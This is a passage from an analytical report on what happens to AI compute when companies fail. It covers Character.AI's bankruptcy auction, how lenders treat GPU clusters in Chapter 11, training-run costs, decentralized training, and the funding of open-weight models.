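The auction had two winners. Smirks and Pangs won the brand, website, apps and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to Character.AI's own *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Octave Fund I, a venture fund, formed Smirks and Pangs in November and owns it, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence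 to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with some legal claims. Both sales still needed a judge's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

Neither sale included chips, because Character.AI rented its compute. If the service had closed, the owners of the chips would have had to find new tenants. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, $7 million a month rents about 3,500 H100s, far fewer than the 50,000 H200s whose lease Anthropic decided not to renew in November. Those 3,500 will probably stay in use, since the buyer plans to keep the service running. The failure of a much larger tenant could lower rents across the market. Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 would have rented about 930,000 H100s at October's price. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers would still own the chips but would have to cut rents to find new tenants.

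It can be hard to say what an AI company owns apart from its chips. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) raises this problem for businesses that depend on licensed data and rented cloud services. Spencer Fane, another law firm, suggests in *The New Distressed Asset* that a failed AI company's most valuable asset may be its data, because developers want human-written text to train their next models.

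Character.AI has 21 million user accounts, and its users' chats became the most disputed part of the sale. The buyer will get adults' accounts and chat histories but not those of users under 18. Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, since users will keep access to their own chats. In October, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, along with 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked the judge to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states also set nine conditions for any sale, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract. The signed version requires a court order that lets the chats be transferred without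 anyone's further consent. Character.AI's privacy promises in the contract lapse when the sale closes, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

The AI models went to the same private buyer, so the public has not gained a free model from this failure either. Anyone can download the open-weight models that Character.AI adapted, but they could already do that before it went bankrupt.

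### A company that owned its chips

A neocloud that misses a payment on a loan secured by its H100 GPUs could file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while a judge supervises what happens to its debts and property.

Once the neocloud files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay bars creditors from seizing its property, including the servers. Some companies file mainly for this reason. Law360's *Catching Up With New Bankruptcy Case Action* mentions a property-data and AI firm that sought protection to hold off a foreclosure. The neocloud's lenders can ask the judge to lift the stay, or to make the neocloud compensate them for the value the chips lose during it. If prices fall by a third a year, a cluster worth $430 million loses about $14 million in the first month, so the lenders will want a quick sale.

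A secured lender has first claim on the proceeds from its collateral. If the neocloud owes $700 million and the chips are worth $430 million, only $430 million of the lender's claim is secured. The other $270 million ranks equally with the claims of unpaid suppliers, who get nothing from the chips. The neocloud also needs cash for electricity and staff during the bankruptcy case, and new lenders usually insist on being repaid before older ones. NFN8 Group, a Bitcoin miner that filed for Chapter 11 in February 2026 after a fire, borrowed $2.75 million this way, according to *Bitcoin Mining Company NFN8 Group Files Chapter 11*.

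The neocloud can then ask the judge to approve a sale under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. It usually signs up an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price. Other buyers can bid higher, and the winner takes the assets free of the old owner's debts. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. The judge approved the bidding rules on 4 November, 23 days after the company filed. The company scheduled the auction for 1 December and expects to complete the sales around 31 December, 80 days after filing. Bidding raised the cash offer for the platform from $10 million to $24.7 million.

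These auctions suit large buyers. ElevenFlo's *Poolin Technology Files Chapter 11, Lines Up $52M Sale to Thor CALAP* reports that Poolin, another Bitcoin miner, filed for Chapter 11 in July 2026 and proposed that rival bidders put down 5% of their cash offer. At that rate, the deposit on a $430 million cluster would be $21.5 million. Sellers can also split their assets into lots. The Block's *Former bitcoin miner Poolin files Chapter 11, sets $52 million floor bid* reports that Poolin was prepared to sell its two sites separately if that raised more for creditors. A laboratory could therefore buy a single server only if selling the cluster in small lots raised more for creditors than selling it whole.

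The lender can also bid, and unless the judge limits this right, it can pay with the debt it is owed. Anyone else has to pay cash. If the best cash offer for the cluster is $300 million and the lender thinks it can get $430 million for the chips, it can bid $301 million of its debt and take them. If someone offers $450 million in cash, the lender can let that bidder win and take the money. A bargain hunter has to offer more than the lender thinks the chips are worth, so a price of ten cents on the dollar is unlikely unless the lender expects to get very little for them.

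Lenders use this right in ordinary bankruptcies. When the restaurant owner FAT Brands sold its chains in April 2026, lenders took most of them in exchange for existing debt, and only two sold for cash, for $10.5 million in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAT Brands Reaches Bankruptcy Sale Agreements for All Brands* (2026).

The neocloud can keep the customer contracts it wants and reject the rest. The law firm Baker Donelson says this rule covers agreements for cloud services and GPUs, though some contracts cannot pass to a new owner without the other side's consent. During a shortage, the rule can hurt customers. If a customer has agreed to pay $2 an hour and the market price is $2.74, a buyer may want the cluster without that contract, which would leave the customer with a claim for damages but no chips. During a glut, the buyer will want to keep customers who agreed to pay more than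 the market price.

A buyer that takes over a contract must first pay whatever the bankrupt company owes under it. In the 2025 sale of PCH, a sweepstakes company, this cost about $378,000 on top of a cash price of $7.1 million, according to an opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. For a buyer of a computing cluster, paying is often worthwhile because a cluster with paying customers is worth more than an empty one.

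In *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026), one adviser said that a failed neocloud's assets would probably be sold and repriced, but would not disappear. Another warned customers that they might struggle to find replacement capacity.

### Special-purpose companies and guarantees

Many chips would stay out of the neocloud's bankruptcy because they belong to a special-purpose company, set up so that the parent's other creditors have no claim on it. McNulty describes such an arrangement for Colossus 2, a cluster used by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. It combined about $7.5 billion from shareholders, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, with $12.5 billion of debt. The special-purpose company buys the GPUs and leases them to xAI for five years. If xAI stopped paying, the special-purpose company would still own the chips and could look for another tenant. Its lenders, Apollo and Diameter,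 have a claim on the chips but not on the rest of xAI.

In June 2025 xAI also borrowed $5 billion against the original Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, or $25,000 per GPU. If xAI defaults, the lenders have the right to take over the cluster and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. An H100 rented at $2.74 an hour all year would bring in about $24,000 before running costs, so the lenders would have good reason to take over the cluster if they could keep it busy at close to October 2026 rents.

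McNulty doubts that lenders would find this easy. She calculates that a cluster of that size would lose about 50 GPUs a day at a 9% annual failure rate, though Meta's newer 3% rate implies about 16. The cluster's staff know which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, and little of that knowledge is written down. If they leave, the lender has a cluster that may not work properly and no reliable way to price it. Aircraft lenders can consult certified appraisers, maintenance logs and a global registry. GPU lenders have rental indexes that began only in 2024, and xAI's lenders charged up to 12.5% interest. These problems make lenders less eager to run a cluster themselves, but they are also a reason to keep the staff and sell or rent out the cluster as a working business.

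Guarantees further reduce the chance of a forced sale, as long as the guarantor can pay. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's site in Ohio, which Feeley cites, covers land, power and buildings, not chips. If OpenAI stopped paying, its landlord could collect from Nvidia and would not have to sell anything. Nvidia would then be paying for a building without a tenant, so it would want to find another one, preferably one that uses Nvidia's chips. Other strong companies do the same for their customers. Google backs leases for the neocloud Fluidstack, and TensorWave, which rents out only AMD chips, relies on AMD's credit for a $6.5 billion lease in Texas, according to Second Order by TKN.

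### What a $1 billion cluster is worth to its lender

Feeley's hypothetical cluster, bought for $1 billion with $700 million of debt, illustrates how much a lender could lose. He assumes that its resale value fell as much as SemiAnalysis's composite index of H100 rents, which dropped 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. The cluster would then be worth about $430 million. If the company has repaid none of the loan, a sale at that price would leave the lender about $270 million short.

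The result depends heavily on his choice of index. One-year contract prices fell by 43% over the same period, which would make the cluster worth about $570 million. By March 2026 they had recovered to 21% below their starting level. The cluster would then be worth about $790 million, and the lender could recover its whole loan by selling it.

If the lender is short of money, it can sell the cluster, break it up, or run it and collect the rent. The table shows estimated earnings from running the cluster. The estimates assume that the $1 billion bought about 26,700 H100 GPUs, in eight-GPU servers at $300,000 each, and that customers rent each GPU 80% of the time. Running costs are 47 cents per GPU-hour, as in the earlier calculation, and rents fall by a third each year. The estimates exclude interest and any fee for an outside operator.

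| Lender's income after running costs | Rent starts at $2.74 an hour | Rent starts at $1.37 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $402 million | $146 million |
| Second year | $232 million | $61 million |
| Third year | $118 million | $4 million |
| Fourth year | $42 million | Switched off |
| Total | $794 million | $211 million |

At October 2026 rents, the lender would earn more than the $700 million it is owed by running the cluster, and nearly as much in the first year as Feeley's resale price, so it would be foolish to sell for $430 million. If a crash halved rents, running the cluster would bring in only $211 million, or about $63,000 for each server that cost $300,000 (21 cents on the dollar), and the lender should accept any cash offer above that. Rents would have to drop to about $1.03 an hour, more than 60% below their October level, before the lender would do better to accept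 the ten cents on the dollar that Doctorow asked his Seattle audience to imagine.

Some buyers could afford to pay more than $211 million. A company already paying for empty space with power would spend only 21 cents an hour on electricity and upkeep. On the same assumptions, it could earn about $420 million from the cluster at the halved rent. A hyperscaler with a finished hall and no chips for it could therefore easily outbid a buyer who had to rent space.

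Breaking up the cluster has costs that the table does not include. Workers would have to dismantle, test and ship more than 3,300 servers. The servers would lose the fast network connecting them, and the customers' contracts would be no use to people buying single machines. Selling that many servers could also take months, with prices falling by about 3% a month. Lenders will probably break up a cluster only when its location is bad, its chips are too old to attract customers, or somebody wants the power for newer chips.

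Even if the cluster stays whole, a sale can make its compute cheaper. The original owner, who paid $1 billion and needed a 10% return over five years, had to charge about $2.00 an hour. A buyer who paid $430 million and planned to use the chips for three more years could break even at about $1.51. The buyer will charge that little only if competitors force it to. After the telecom crash, carriers that had shed their debts in bankruptcy forced prices down in this way. While chips are scarce, the buyer can charge the market price and keep the difference.

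### Projects that never opened

A developer that fails early may leave very few chips behind. Some neoclouds use delayed-draw loans, which lenders pay out in stages. Lambda's lenders pay out only as each new hall switches on, according to Second Order by TKN, so a hall that never opens gets no loan money. An unfinished project may also lack a customer. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, paused a planned site in Wyoming after failing to win customers including Google, as Collins (2026) reported in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*.

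TensorWave had a lease and AMD's support, but its hall in Texas still had no construction money at the end of October. Firmus, which rents GPUs to companies including Meta and OpenAI, withdrew its share offering in October and had to pay up to $550 million in advance for chips by December. Neither company had failed. If TensorWave failed at this stage, its landlord might be left with a plot and plans for a building. If Firmus failed, its creditors might have a claim to undelivered chips, which the supplier could sell to somebody else at full price if demand was still strong.

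Poolin ordered too much mining equipment for its Texas sites because it expected as much as 600 megawatts of power, but the utility initially allowed it 100. It lost $8.8 million selling the excess over the next few years. An AI company in the same position could be forced to sell new GPUs cheaply, which is probably the best chance for small buyers to get unused chips.

The opening bid for Poolin's sites also helps test Feeley's claim that lenders will recover more from power than from chips. Thor CALAP opened the bidding at $52 million for both sites, including their power rights and equipment. That is about $520,000 per megawatt if the sites still have only 100 megawatts. At that rate, the 44 or so megawatts Feeley's cluster would need would cost $23 million, while he thinks its chips would fetch $430 million. Finished data centres are worth far more than mining sites, which usually need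 new buildings and cooling before they can hold AI servers. But the offer suggests that a grid connection alone is not worth more than the chips it could power.

### The failures so far

Few neoclouds have gone under, so most of the evidence comes from Bitcoin miners.

| Company | What it had | Buyer and price |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North, bankrupt September 2022 | Data centres for cryptocurrency mining | Crusoe bought some containers for just under $1.55 million |
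| Core Scientific, bankrupt December 2022 | Mining machines, buildings and power | No buyer; it reorganised and kept its sites |
| Genesis Cloud, in liquidation | GPUs for rent | No announced buyer or price |
| NFN8 Group, bankrupt February 2026 | Mining business using leased equipment | Seeking a buyer when it filed |
| Data centre affiliated with Texas A&M University, in bankruptcy by May 2026 | Data and research centre | Seeking alternatives to a planned sale |
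| Poolin, bankrupt July 2026 | Two powered sites in Texas | Opening bid of $52 million from Thor CALAP |
| Character.AI, bankrupt October 2026 | Chatbot service on rented compute | Smirks and Pangs, over $32 million; Disney, $20 million for a licence |

Genesis Cloud, a small Munich company that went into liquidation, is the closest match to the neoclouds in this report's argument about surplus chips. It had raised only $6.6 million and rented out gaming GPUs before adding H100s in November 2023. According to Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud*, it had cut its rent for an RTX 3080 from $0.90 an hour to $0.30 in less than a year, but Bizety could only guess at the cause of the liquidation. One small company with cheap gaming cards is weak evidence of what would happen to a cluster worth billions.

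Core Scientific is the most instructive of the miners because it gave up many of its machines but kept its sites. In early 2023 it handed more than 27,000 mining machines to a lender, NYDIG, to settle a debt of about $39 million. It left bankruptcy in January 2024 with sites that it then used to host CoreWeave's GPUs. CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for the whole company in July 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer in October.

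Compute North's containers also went to a company that moved into AI, Crusoe, which was a miner at the time and now builds AI data centres. The sale, reported in the Bitcoin Street Journal's *Bankrupt Compute North Sells $1.55M in Assets to Flared-Gas Bitcoin Miner*, raised a tiny part of the $100 million to $500 million that Compute North had expected from its assets. A bankrupt data centre can also have trouble finding any buyer, as the Texas A&M centre did in the case Lever (2026) reported in *Texas A&M Data Center Seeks New Buyer For Ch. 11 Sale*.

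NFN8's machines could end up with many small owners, because the company owed money to more than 250 equipment lessors. Each lessor that owns its machines can reclaim them, and a lessor with only a few has little choice but to sell them or pay someone else to run them. AI chips that many small investors lease to one operator might reach the second-hand market in the same way, but lenders that finance large clusters usually have a claim on all the chips.

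### Who would get the machines

If a large neocloud fails, its lenders will probably get control of the chips first. Many of them are private credit funds and life insurers with little experience of running data centres, so they would hire an operator or sell to a company that already has power and customers. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) describes December deals involving the Bitcoin miner Hut 8, Blackstone and Amazon's cloud business as depending on access to power and commitments from customers. A university would be an unlikely buyer because it has neither. Feeley adds that a government might step in if it thought a powered site was too important to shut down.

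According to McNulty, CoreWeave had $18.8 billion of debt secured by GPUs, held through several special-purpose companies. If those loans covered 70% of the chips' cost, as in Feeley's example, the chips cost about $27 billion, or more if CoreWeave has already repaid part of the debt. $27 billion is only about 6% of the roughly $440 billion that the four largest technology companies would spend on chips and other computing hardware in 2026 if 60% of their planned spending goes to it.

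Nobody has good data on how much of a failed cluster would reach the second-hand market. If lenders sold a tenth of CoreWeave's pledged chips piecemeal and kept the rest running, about 9,000 eight-GPU servers would go on sale. That is very little compared with the industry's spending, but enough to give 100 universities 90 servers each. Outsiders could use the other nine-tenths only by renting GPU-hours, at whatever price the new owners could get.

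## Could open-source developers use the surplus?

If CoreWeave's lenders sold 9,000 second-hand servers, an open-source developer who bought one would need a room with enough power and cooling. A developer who wanted to train a large model would need hundreds of servers with fast links between them. Premise 5, that open-source developers can buy or rent the hardware, therefore depends on power, cooling and networking as well as price.

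### Power, cooling and links

Nvidia mounts most H100s in groups of eight on a shared circuit board inside a large server, and these chips do not fit the slot used for a gaming card. Its newest systems come as liquid-cooled racks that weigh over a tonne, so a buyer would need pipes, pumps and perhaps a stronger floor.

A single H100 server is easier to house, but it can still draw 10.2 kilowatts, almost six times what an ordinary American wall socket supplies. Cooling brings the total to about 13 kilowatts. Nvidia also made some A100s and H100s as plug-in cards that draw 300 to 350 watts. A hobbyist could fit one in a desktop computer with extra fans, but neoclouds probably own few of these cards.

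| Buyer | What it could install | Power, including cooling | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | One or two plug-in cards | Under 1 kW | Run and adapt small models |
| Laboratory | One or two eight-GPU H100 servers | 13 to 27 kW | Run models with several hundred billion parameters, train small ones |
| University computing centre | Perhaps 90 such servers | 1.2 MW | Train a large model, slowly |
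| Commercial data centre | Liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs | More than 100 kW each | Train or run the largest models |

Large training runs need fast links between GPUs. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that GPUs inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, compared with tens of gigabytes a second between servers in a good data centre and a few hundred megabits a second over the public internet. Passing 100 gigabytes of corrections between machines would take a fifth of a second at 500 gigabytes a second, two seconds at 50, and about 45 minutes at 300 megabits a second. Ordinary training exchanges corrections at every step, so a university that bought 90 servers would also have to buy the network that joins them.

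Renting avoids these problems because the owner has already dealt with them, and it may also be cheaper. Suppose a laboratory buys an H100 server for $30,000, a tenth of its original price, and keeps it for five years in a room that costs nothing. The purchase and upkeep come to about $11,600 a year even if the server sits idle, and electricity adds 13 cents per GPU-hour. By the earlier calculation, lenders would accept that price only if rents had fallen to about $1.03 per GPU-hour. At that rent, owning is cheaper than renting only if the laboratory uses more than about 12,900 GPU-hours a year, equivalent to running all eight chips for almost ten weeks.

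*DeepLoop* (2026), an academic study of language models that pass text through the same layers several times, used about 10,700 GPU-hours. One project of that size a year would not quite justify buying the server. By renting 64 GPUs, the laboratory could also finish in one week instead of the eight weeks it would need on its own eight GPUs.

### What a large training run costs

Engineers measure training in operations, each a single multiplication or addition. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second. If a training job gets 40% of that, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes

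10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 6.9 million GPU-hours

At $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, this would cost about $16 million. At $0.50 an hour it would cost $3.5 million, but rents would have to fall by more than 80% from their October 2026 level to get that low. An owner paying for space would switch the chips off if rents fell just below $0.50. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 3,200 linked H100s drawing more than 5 megawatts. A university with 90 servers would need 13 months.

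A run of that size would match the largest open models with published figures. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from a start-up that builds coding models, estimates their compute as

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the model, and in about four more operations as the corrections pass back, for a total of about six. Only active parameters count because most recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use a small part of their parameters for each token. The costs below use the same 40% and the same two rents.

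| Open model | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2.35 | Cost at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 million | $15.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 million | $10.8 million | $2.3 million |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4.8 million | $1.0 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 million | $4.2 million | $0.9 million |
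| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 million | $4.1 million | $0.9 million |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in the first half of 2026, beat earlier open models on reasoning tests, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and probably took more compute than anything in the table.

The 40% figure is optimistic. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the GPU-hours used for DeepSeek V3, Olmo 3.1 and Apertus-70B. By Magic's formula, those runs achieved 24% to 33% of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, although some of the hours may have been used for work other than the main run. At 30%, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 9.3 million GPU-hours and costs $22 million, or $4.6 million at the crash price.

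Better methods could cut the cost of training far more than cheap chips would. Magic matched V4 Pro's base model (the model before its final stages of training) at predicting unseen text with about a fiftieth of the operations, for roughly $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, predicted text better than every open base model Magic tested. But models that predict text equally well may not be equally skilled. After brief further training on mathematics problems, Magic's larger model solved 72% of a test set and its smaller one 31%. The finished V4 Pro, which had probably had far more of that training, solved 65%. Magic has not yet released its models, so open developers cannot simply copy its method.

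### What the sum leaves out

The sum covers one successful run, and developers also pay for many runs they never release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of compute, compared what MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI spent on computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released about three months later. It published the result as *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

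Magic, too, did most of its computing before the final run. Between early 2026 and September it made three full-scale runs totalling 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations, of which the last used 22%. It also tested each proposed change on three smaller models first, so the low price of its final run depended on a long series of experiments. In *DeepLoop*, a far smaller project, 35% of the GPU-hours went into the published results.

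If the final run takes a third of the compute, a developer aiming at 10²⁵ operations needs 21 million GPU-hours, which cost $49 million at $2.35 an hour or $10 million at $0.50. Ten engineers at an assumed $300,000 each would add $3 million a year. If a crash cut rents to $0.50, the total for a one-year project would fall from about $52 million to $13 million, excluding data.

Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* gives the best recent account of the whole budget for building a model. It describes a model with 400 billion parameters that the American start-up released in early 2026. Arcee rented 2,048 of Nvidia's B300s, the latest Blackwell chips, for 33 days, or 1.6 million GPU-hours. Even at $5 an hour, that would come to about $8 million. The company spent $20 million in six months on four models, including salaries, storage and data. Another company curated the model's 17 trillion tokens of training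 data, more than 8 trillion of them written by AI models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the $20 million was about half of the venture capital Arcee had raised.

Cheap compute can also use up a small team's time. Marin, a project that publishes its code, data and failed experiments as it goes, began at Stanford in 2024 on chips lent by Google. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes how the team began training a 32-billion-parameter model on whatever chips were free between other people's reservations. Google could take the chips back at any time, the model's error kept jumping, and the one full-time employee could not keep up. The run finished only after the team changed the model's design and moved to a stable cluster.

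Marin now has ten full-time staff, and Hall says its much larger current run is "almost boringly well" behaved. Hardware failures no longer stop the run, because the team's software restarts it automatically. But developing that software took a year and a paid team, and cheaper GPUs would not have provided either.

### Training over the internet

Developers could also avoid needing a big cluster by joining scattered machines over the internet, but this is far too slow with ordinary training methods. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take about 5,000 years to train this way over typical home connections, because every machine would have to send its corrections to the others about 235,000 times.

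The usual remedy, called DiLoCo, is to communicate less often. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. It then sends the others only the difference between its starting and ending copies, and every site applies the average of these differences before starting again. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. The sites trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, then spent about eight minutes exchanging results.

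Newer projects also send less data. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which makes the message 146 times smaller than if the site sent every change as a 32-bit number. The site saves most of what it did not send and adds it to the next round, so little information is permanently lost.

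| Run | Size and training text | Who took part | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved sites with eight H100s each | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved sites on its Psyche network | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | 17 sites on average, each with at least eight B200s, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10²³ |
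| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion, 500 billion tokens | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, open to anyone | 2.6 × 10²² |

The last column applies Magic's formula. The largest of these runs used about a twentieth of the operations that went into V4 Pro.

Quality has improved unevenly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%, Lidin and colleagues measured 33% for INTELLECT-1 and 24% for an early version of Consilience. Covenant-72B reached 67%, slightly above the 66% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. That is a success for the method, but Llama 2 dates from 2023.

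The loss of efficiency depends on how scattered the machines are. INTELLECT-1's chips spent 82% of their time computing and Covenant-72B's 94.5%. Pluralis-8B got 63% as much training out of each unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s would have, even though it ran on home computers that joined and left the run more than 600 times each. These percentages don't capture the further loss that occurs when copies of a model train separately and drift apart. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the compute, and estimates that 10,000 sites might need six times as many operations as a single cluster to reach the same quality.

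Neither of the 2026 networks could train a leading model in reasonable time. Performing 10²⁵ operations would take about four years at Covenant-72B's pace with its full 20 sites, and 36 years at Pluralis-8B's pace. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than those of the largest models, but were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models' runs. It doubted that internet runs would catch up this decade. The two 2026 runs did not keep up the twentyfold growth, since both fall within or below the range of sizes Epoch AI gave for 2025.

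A sale of second-hand servers could create more participants of the sort Covenant-72B relied on. If 100 universities each had 90 H100 servers, their 72,000 chips could do 10²⁵ operations in about four days at the speed assumed earlier, or in 40 days if connecting over the internet made them a tenth as efficient. Nobody has yet coordinated more than a few hundred data-centre chips this way. But volunteers have supplied computing power on this scale to Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research. Epoch AI estimates that Folding@home's peak speed would do 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

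Some training work is easier to spread across separate machines than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect improved the reasoning of an open model from Alibaba. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and a central group scored them and updated the model. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster, which suggests that developers who can afford a single cluster still prefer it. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports that 16 separate GPUs, working over the internet, trained a very small model about as well as a central cluster would have. The model was a mixture of experts with 2 billion parameters, and dividing the experts among the GPUs reduced the memory each one needed.

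Models from such networks may not all be open. In Pluralis's design, each machine holds only part of the model, and a planned extension would prevent anyone from extracting all of it. This would give contributors something to sell, but people could not download the model and run it themselves.

### Work that needs less

Running a trained model mainly requires enough memory to hold it. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 gigabytes, so a model with 284 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits easily if most of its parameters take four bits each. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes engineers running that model on one server of AMD's MI250 chips, which date from 2021. They had to correct errors in its output and speed it up, partly because software had to unpack the four-bit numbers on chips that predate the format. With 16 long requests at once, the server processed about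 10,000 input tokens a second, enough for a department or a small company.

Kimi K3, the strongest open model, takes up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, so it would need at least three H100 servers. Moonshot AI lists it for a newer Dell server whose eight B300 GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. A laboratory with one salvaged H100 server would have to use a smaller model.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a little more training, can be very cheap. *Buy versus Build* gives figures for SEA-LION, a family of models adapted to Southeast Asian languages. The 9-billion-parameter version took 1,350 H100-hours, or one week on a single server, and cost about $3,200 at $2.35 an hour. The 70-billion-parameter version took about 76,000 GPU-hours, which cost $179,000 at the same rate and would have cost $38,000 at $0.50 an hour.

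Academic projects vary as widely in the compute they use. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports the cost of a month of AI-assisted work on models of living cells. The work used 2,020 GPU-hours, worth $4,040 at an assumed $2.00 an hour, and access to DeepSeek's models cost almost as much. Specialised models can need far less compute than general ones. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) mentions a DNA model from the same group that competes with Evo 2, although Evo 2 is 40 times larger and took about 2,000 times more operations to train.

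Cheap compute matters most to projects between these extremes. If a crash cut rents to $0.50, the virtual-cell researchers would save about $3,000, less than a month's pay for one of them. The SEA-LION team would have saved about $140,000 on its larger model, and a saving of that size would decide whether many laboratories try to build one. Developers at the top end would still need $13 million.

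### Who pays for open models

Premise 6, that open models are good enough to build on, was stronger in autumn 2026 than when Doctorow first argued for it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, put the gap at perhaps three to five months after Kimi K3's release. But most of these models come from companies that the boom supports. If investors lose faith in AI, the crash that makes chips cheap could also stop new open models from being released.

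These companies were already short of money and chips before any crash. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in a year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked compute, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. PYMNTS reported in August 2026, in *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes*, that US start-ups were racing to build open rivals to the Chinese models while venture capitalists showed little interest. OpenAI, which used 2.1 million H100-hours on its open model gpt-oss, was losing more than $10 billion a quarter by the autumn.

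Some suppliers of open models don't depend on AI investors. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba has its shopping sites, and Nvidia gives away models that increase demand for its chips. Chinese developers are also earning more abroad, as Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) described in October. A crash would reduce some of this funding, Nvidia's most of all, but it probably wouldn't end all of it at once.

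Developers who publish their data and code as well as their weights are more exposed, because they have less to sell. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the strict definition of open source requires. Marin publishes its data recipe. It is training its current model on CoreWeave's GPUs and is due to finish the main training on 1 December 2026. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife is paying for the GPUs. This is the largest fully open training run to date, and it depends on a fortune made from the boom and on a neocloud whose bonds traded as distressed in October.

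The reply to this objection is that developers could keep using the models companies have already released, even after a crash. Doctorow points out on Pluralistic that the American companies licensed theirs irrevocably. Many people already improve open models. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, reports more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. DeepSeek had its large R1 model write out its reasoning on many problems, then trained six smaller open models on the results. The American company Thinking Machines followed the design of DeepSeek V3 for its open model Inkling and began the later stages of its training with examples generated by Kimi K2.5.

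Doctorow's earlier worry that small models would have nothing left to learn from has weakened, because Kimi K3's weights are public and anyone with a suitable server can keep using it to train smaller models. But a crash could stop the release of stronger open models. If no new open model appeared for a year while closed ones kept improving at the same pace, the gap would grow from four months to sixteen. A crash severe enough to stop all open releases would probably slow closed developers too, so the real gap might be smaller.

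Public money could also replace some of what investors withdrew. A Swiss consortium trained Apertus on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The training run took about 6 million GPU-hours. Renting that much compute would cost $14 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour, or $3 million at $0.50. A national science agency could afford either amount, though it would also need to pay for experiments and a permanent staff.

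## Would surplus compute spread capability or concentrate it?

A crash could let many more people train and run models and still leave a few companies with a larger share of the world's compute. Lower rental prices would help everyone who rents compute, while ownership would depend on who bought the failed companies' chips.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

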